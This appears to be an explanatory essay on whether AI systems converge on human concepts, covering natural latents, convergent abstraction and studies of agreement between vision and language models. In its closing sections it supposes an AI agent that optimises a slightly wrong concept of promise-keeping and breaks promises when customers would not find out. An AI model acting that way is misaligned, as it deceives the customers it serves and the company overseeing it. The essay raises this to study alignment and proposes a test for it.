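Suppose that Alice and Bob have different models of the gas, but they give the same probabilities for what they will observe in the two regions, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be calculated from Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural.

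Bob's latent has to contain all the information that the two regions share. Alice can work out the temperature from either region, so it is part of that shared information and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use the full state of the first region as his latent, or the full state of the second. His latent determines Alice's under both choices only if each region alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition.

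The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin 2,000 times in two equal batches, and every possible bias was equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias will be uncertain about that side by at most about 0.12 bits.

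This guarantees only that concepts can be translated, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they are shared. Bob might track every molecule and never single out temperature, even though Alice could calculate it from his records. The guarantee also requires that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell note that many sets of observations have no natural latent.

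They expect many systems to use natural latents where such latents exist, but this is an intuition they haven't proved. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world share, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel would tend to represent it. On this view, a bottleneck helps produce shared concepts, but it needn't be one between teacher and pupil.

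### Different cameras, limits and goals

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* takes the opposite view, that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one.

The essay separates the effects of limits and goals using a game on a grid of 36 pixels. A player moves a cursor and can switch any pixel between black and white, scoring a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could have a separate rule for every pixel, but a program that has to be short would do better to group the pixels into a top half and a bottom half. If the scoring instead favours a white rim and a black centre, a short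 program will group the pixels into rim and centre. The two short programs have the same world, view of it and limits, but they use different categories because they are scored differently.

According to the essay, defenders of natural abstractions therefore have to restrict the hypothesis to systems with similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals. With so many conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems will have identical concepts.

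A defender who replied below the essay accepted only one of these conditions, that the systems share most of their environment. Different sensors slow agreement down but don't prevent it. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their science improved. The defender also said that a failure to agree across different goals and limits would count against the hypothesis, provided the goals require general abilities and the systems have them. A capable system could do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything in detail, but this would take enormous resources.

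This reply makes the hypothesis testable in principle. The pixel game isn't a fair test, because a program can win without any general abilities. But the reply makes the hypothesis hard to refute for now, since its supporters can attribute any disagreement to the system not being capable enough yet.

Another reply was to change the game so that both players use the same board. Each then has to predict what the other will do, so the player that cares about top and bottom also needs the ideas of rim and centre. This is a good answer for systems that deal with people, because they have a reason to learn human categories even if their own goals don't involve them, although learning categories to predict people is different from being guided by those categories.

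### Similar learners under similar pressures

Supporters of a more cautious position, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, expect learners to form the same concepts when they have similar data, limits and tasks, but they don't expect the agreement to survive every change in those conditions. The name comes from convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like either.

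Some pressures, such as the need to save memory, affect nearly every learner, so this position also predicts wide agreement about things like solid objects and numbers. It differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly in what it predicts when conditions change. Its supporters' best example is image networks. Their agreement with people can break down after tiny changes to the pixels, and it depends partly on how the networks receive pictures.

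Supporters of natural abstractions think something other than the teaching bottleneck leads any capable system in our world to human categories. Supporters of convergent abstractions think this is true only of systems whose training resembles human learning or draws on its results.

### Do different AI models agree?

If the world pushes learners towards the same concepts, models trained on different kinds of data should become more alike as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that this was happening and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. They expected models to approach "a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in Discover Magazine's *AI systems are converging on the human perception of reality*). *Are AI models escaping Plato's cave?* lists their three reasons: a model that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable ways to represent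 the world, a larger model is more likely to find a good one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. About 1 per cent would match by chance. The scores were higher than that, and more capable language models scored higher still.

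Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some ways of measuring agreement favour large models. On some measures, two unrelated sets of numbers can look alike when there are few items and each is represented by thousands of numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

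To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recorded the score $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

If shuffled pairs reach 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the whole arrangement of items at once. It stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by counting shared neighbours. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

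Even when vision and language models agree about neighbours, they agree mostly on broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items that could count as neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the share of the ten nearest neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Vision models still agreed well with each other, as did language models. With so many pictures available, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. As the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten.

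Other researchers dispute parts of this picture:

- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself hide a real trend, because the layers with the highest chance scores set the threshold for all the others. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85. They conclude that agreement about the whole arrangement is still an open question.
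- Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they improve. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that they do if the captions are informative. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement was 0.66 with careful descriptions of the pictures, but only 0.26 with short machine-written captions. The best vision–language pairs scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.
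- Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the remaining gap comes from the data and will persist however large models become.

The evidence that different systems share broad groupings has held up under better measurement, but a single shared representation remains unproven. Broad groupings may be enough to decide whether AI systems use different concepts from ours, since two systems can both have a category of cars without agreeing on which two cars are most alike.

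### Why this agreement doesn't settle the question

People took the photographs, chose which ones to publish and wrote the captions. If vision and language models both group cars together, the reason might be that cars resemble one another, that people photograph and describe cars as a kind, or that the networks have similar designs and training. Each explanation predicts the agreement, and if they predict it equally strongly, observing it doesn't change their relative probabilities. Koepke and colleagues say overlapping internet data would be expected to produce the broad agreement they found.

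*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two models can arrange their items similarly without representing the same things. The paper adds that without some account of what makes a representation about one thing and not another, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared view of reality.

Data that doesn't come from human descriptions makes a better test. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven models that predict how atoms interact. Different teams developed the models with different designs and data, but the models organised the surroundings of atoms in very similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. Human captions can't explain this similarity. But the models shared a task, so the result fits both natural and convergent abstractions. It also concerns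 atoms, for which even a sceptic might expect agreement.

To tell those two positions apart, researchers would have to keep the world the same and change the learners' goals, limits or senses, as in the pixel game but with systems that have much broader abilities.

### Predictions for four kinds of concept

The arguments so far lead to different predictions for different kinds of concept. These predictions are in the table and are mostly untested.

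| Concepts | System trained on human text | System trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and physical objects | Close to human categories | Much overlap, especially for living things |
| Colours | Human colour words, with some errors | Boundaries that depend on its sensors and tasks |
| Relatives | Can follow any system that people describe | Parent and child, but not a particular set of terms |
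| Promises and fairness | Agreement in ordinary cases | Little reason to form them unless it deals with people |

Kinds of animal come close to being natural latents. Someone can identify a robin from its song or from its feathers, and once she knows it's a robin, she can learn little more about its feathers from the details of its song. A system with suitable senses and a reason to predict what animals do should therefore find many of the same kinds that people do. It is less certain to share our concepts of human-made objects, because a system that never sits down or pours a drink has less use for the concepts "chair" and "jar".

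*Green* doesn't pass the same test. If one half of a leaf is a yellowish green, the other half probably is too, so knowing only that the leaf is green leaves out something the halves share. The exact hue captures much more of what they share. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect machines to represent hue, but no reason to expect them to divide it where English speakers do. The boundaries may depend on the task, as they seemed to for the networks that recognised objects and scenes.

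Who descends from whom doesn't depend on the learner, but an AI system with a complete family tree can trace any relationship directly. It may never need a category for cousins, let alone the Crow or Omaha kinship terms that go with particular kinds of clan. It could still learn those terms easily, because their definitions are short. For kinship, then, the lack of a teaching bottleneck affects which categories a system would form by itself more than which ones it can understand.

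People make promises by speaking, signing or nodding. These acts have no physical feature in common, and they count as promises only because people treat them as binding. A system that had never observed people would have no reason to form the concept, but one that has to predict them would need something like it, since a person who has promised to come is more likely to turn up. Fairness is a harder case. People disagree about whether it means equal shares or shares according to work or need, so there may be no single human concept for a machine to arrive at.

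These social and moral concepts matter most to anyone who wants AI systems to follow human intentions, because people's instructions depend on them. If a household robot draws the line between jars and bottles in an unusual place, its owner will soon notice. But a company that tells an AI agent to keep its promises to customers may not notice that the agent has learned a slightly different concept, such as "statements that cause trouble if we break them". The two concepts differ only when customers don't find out that a promise was broken.

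A small difference between human and machine concepts can matter a great deal if the system searches hard for the best plan, because the search can pick out exactly the cases where the concepts disagree. Suppose the two concepts agree on 99 per cent of 10,000 possible plans. If breaking a promise unnoticed saves money, the most profitable plan that the agent considers acceptable is likely to be among the 100 on which they disagree.

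If moral concepts are natural abstractions, more capable models should get closer to the human versions. If they are only convergent, the agreement we see now might depend on human text and could weaken as developers change how they train models. Gröger says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that differences in how models represent the world matter for alignment. But even a perfect concept of a promise wouldn't make a system keep its promises, just as it doesn't make people keep theirs. A useful test would therefore give a model chances to break a promise when nobody would find out, and check whether it recognises the promise and whether it keeps it.
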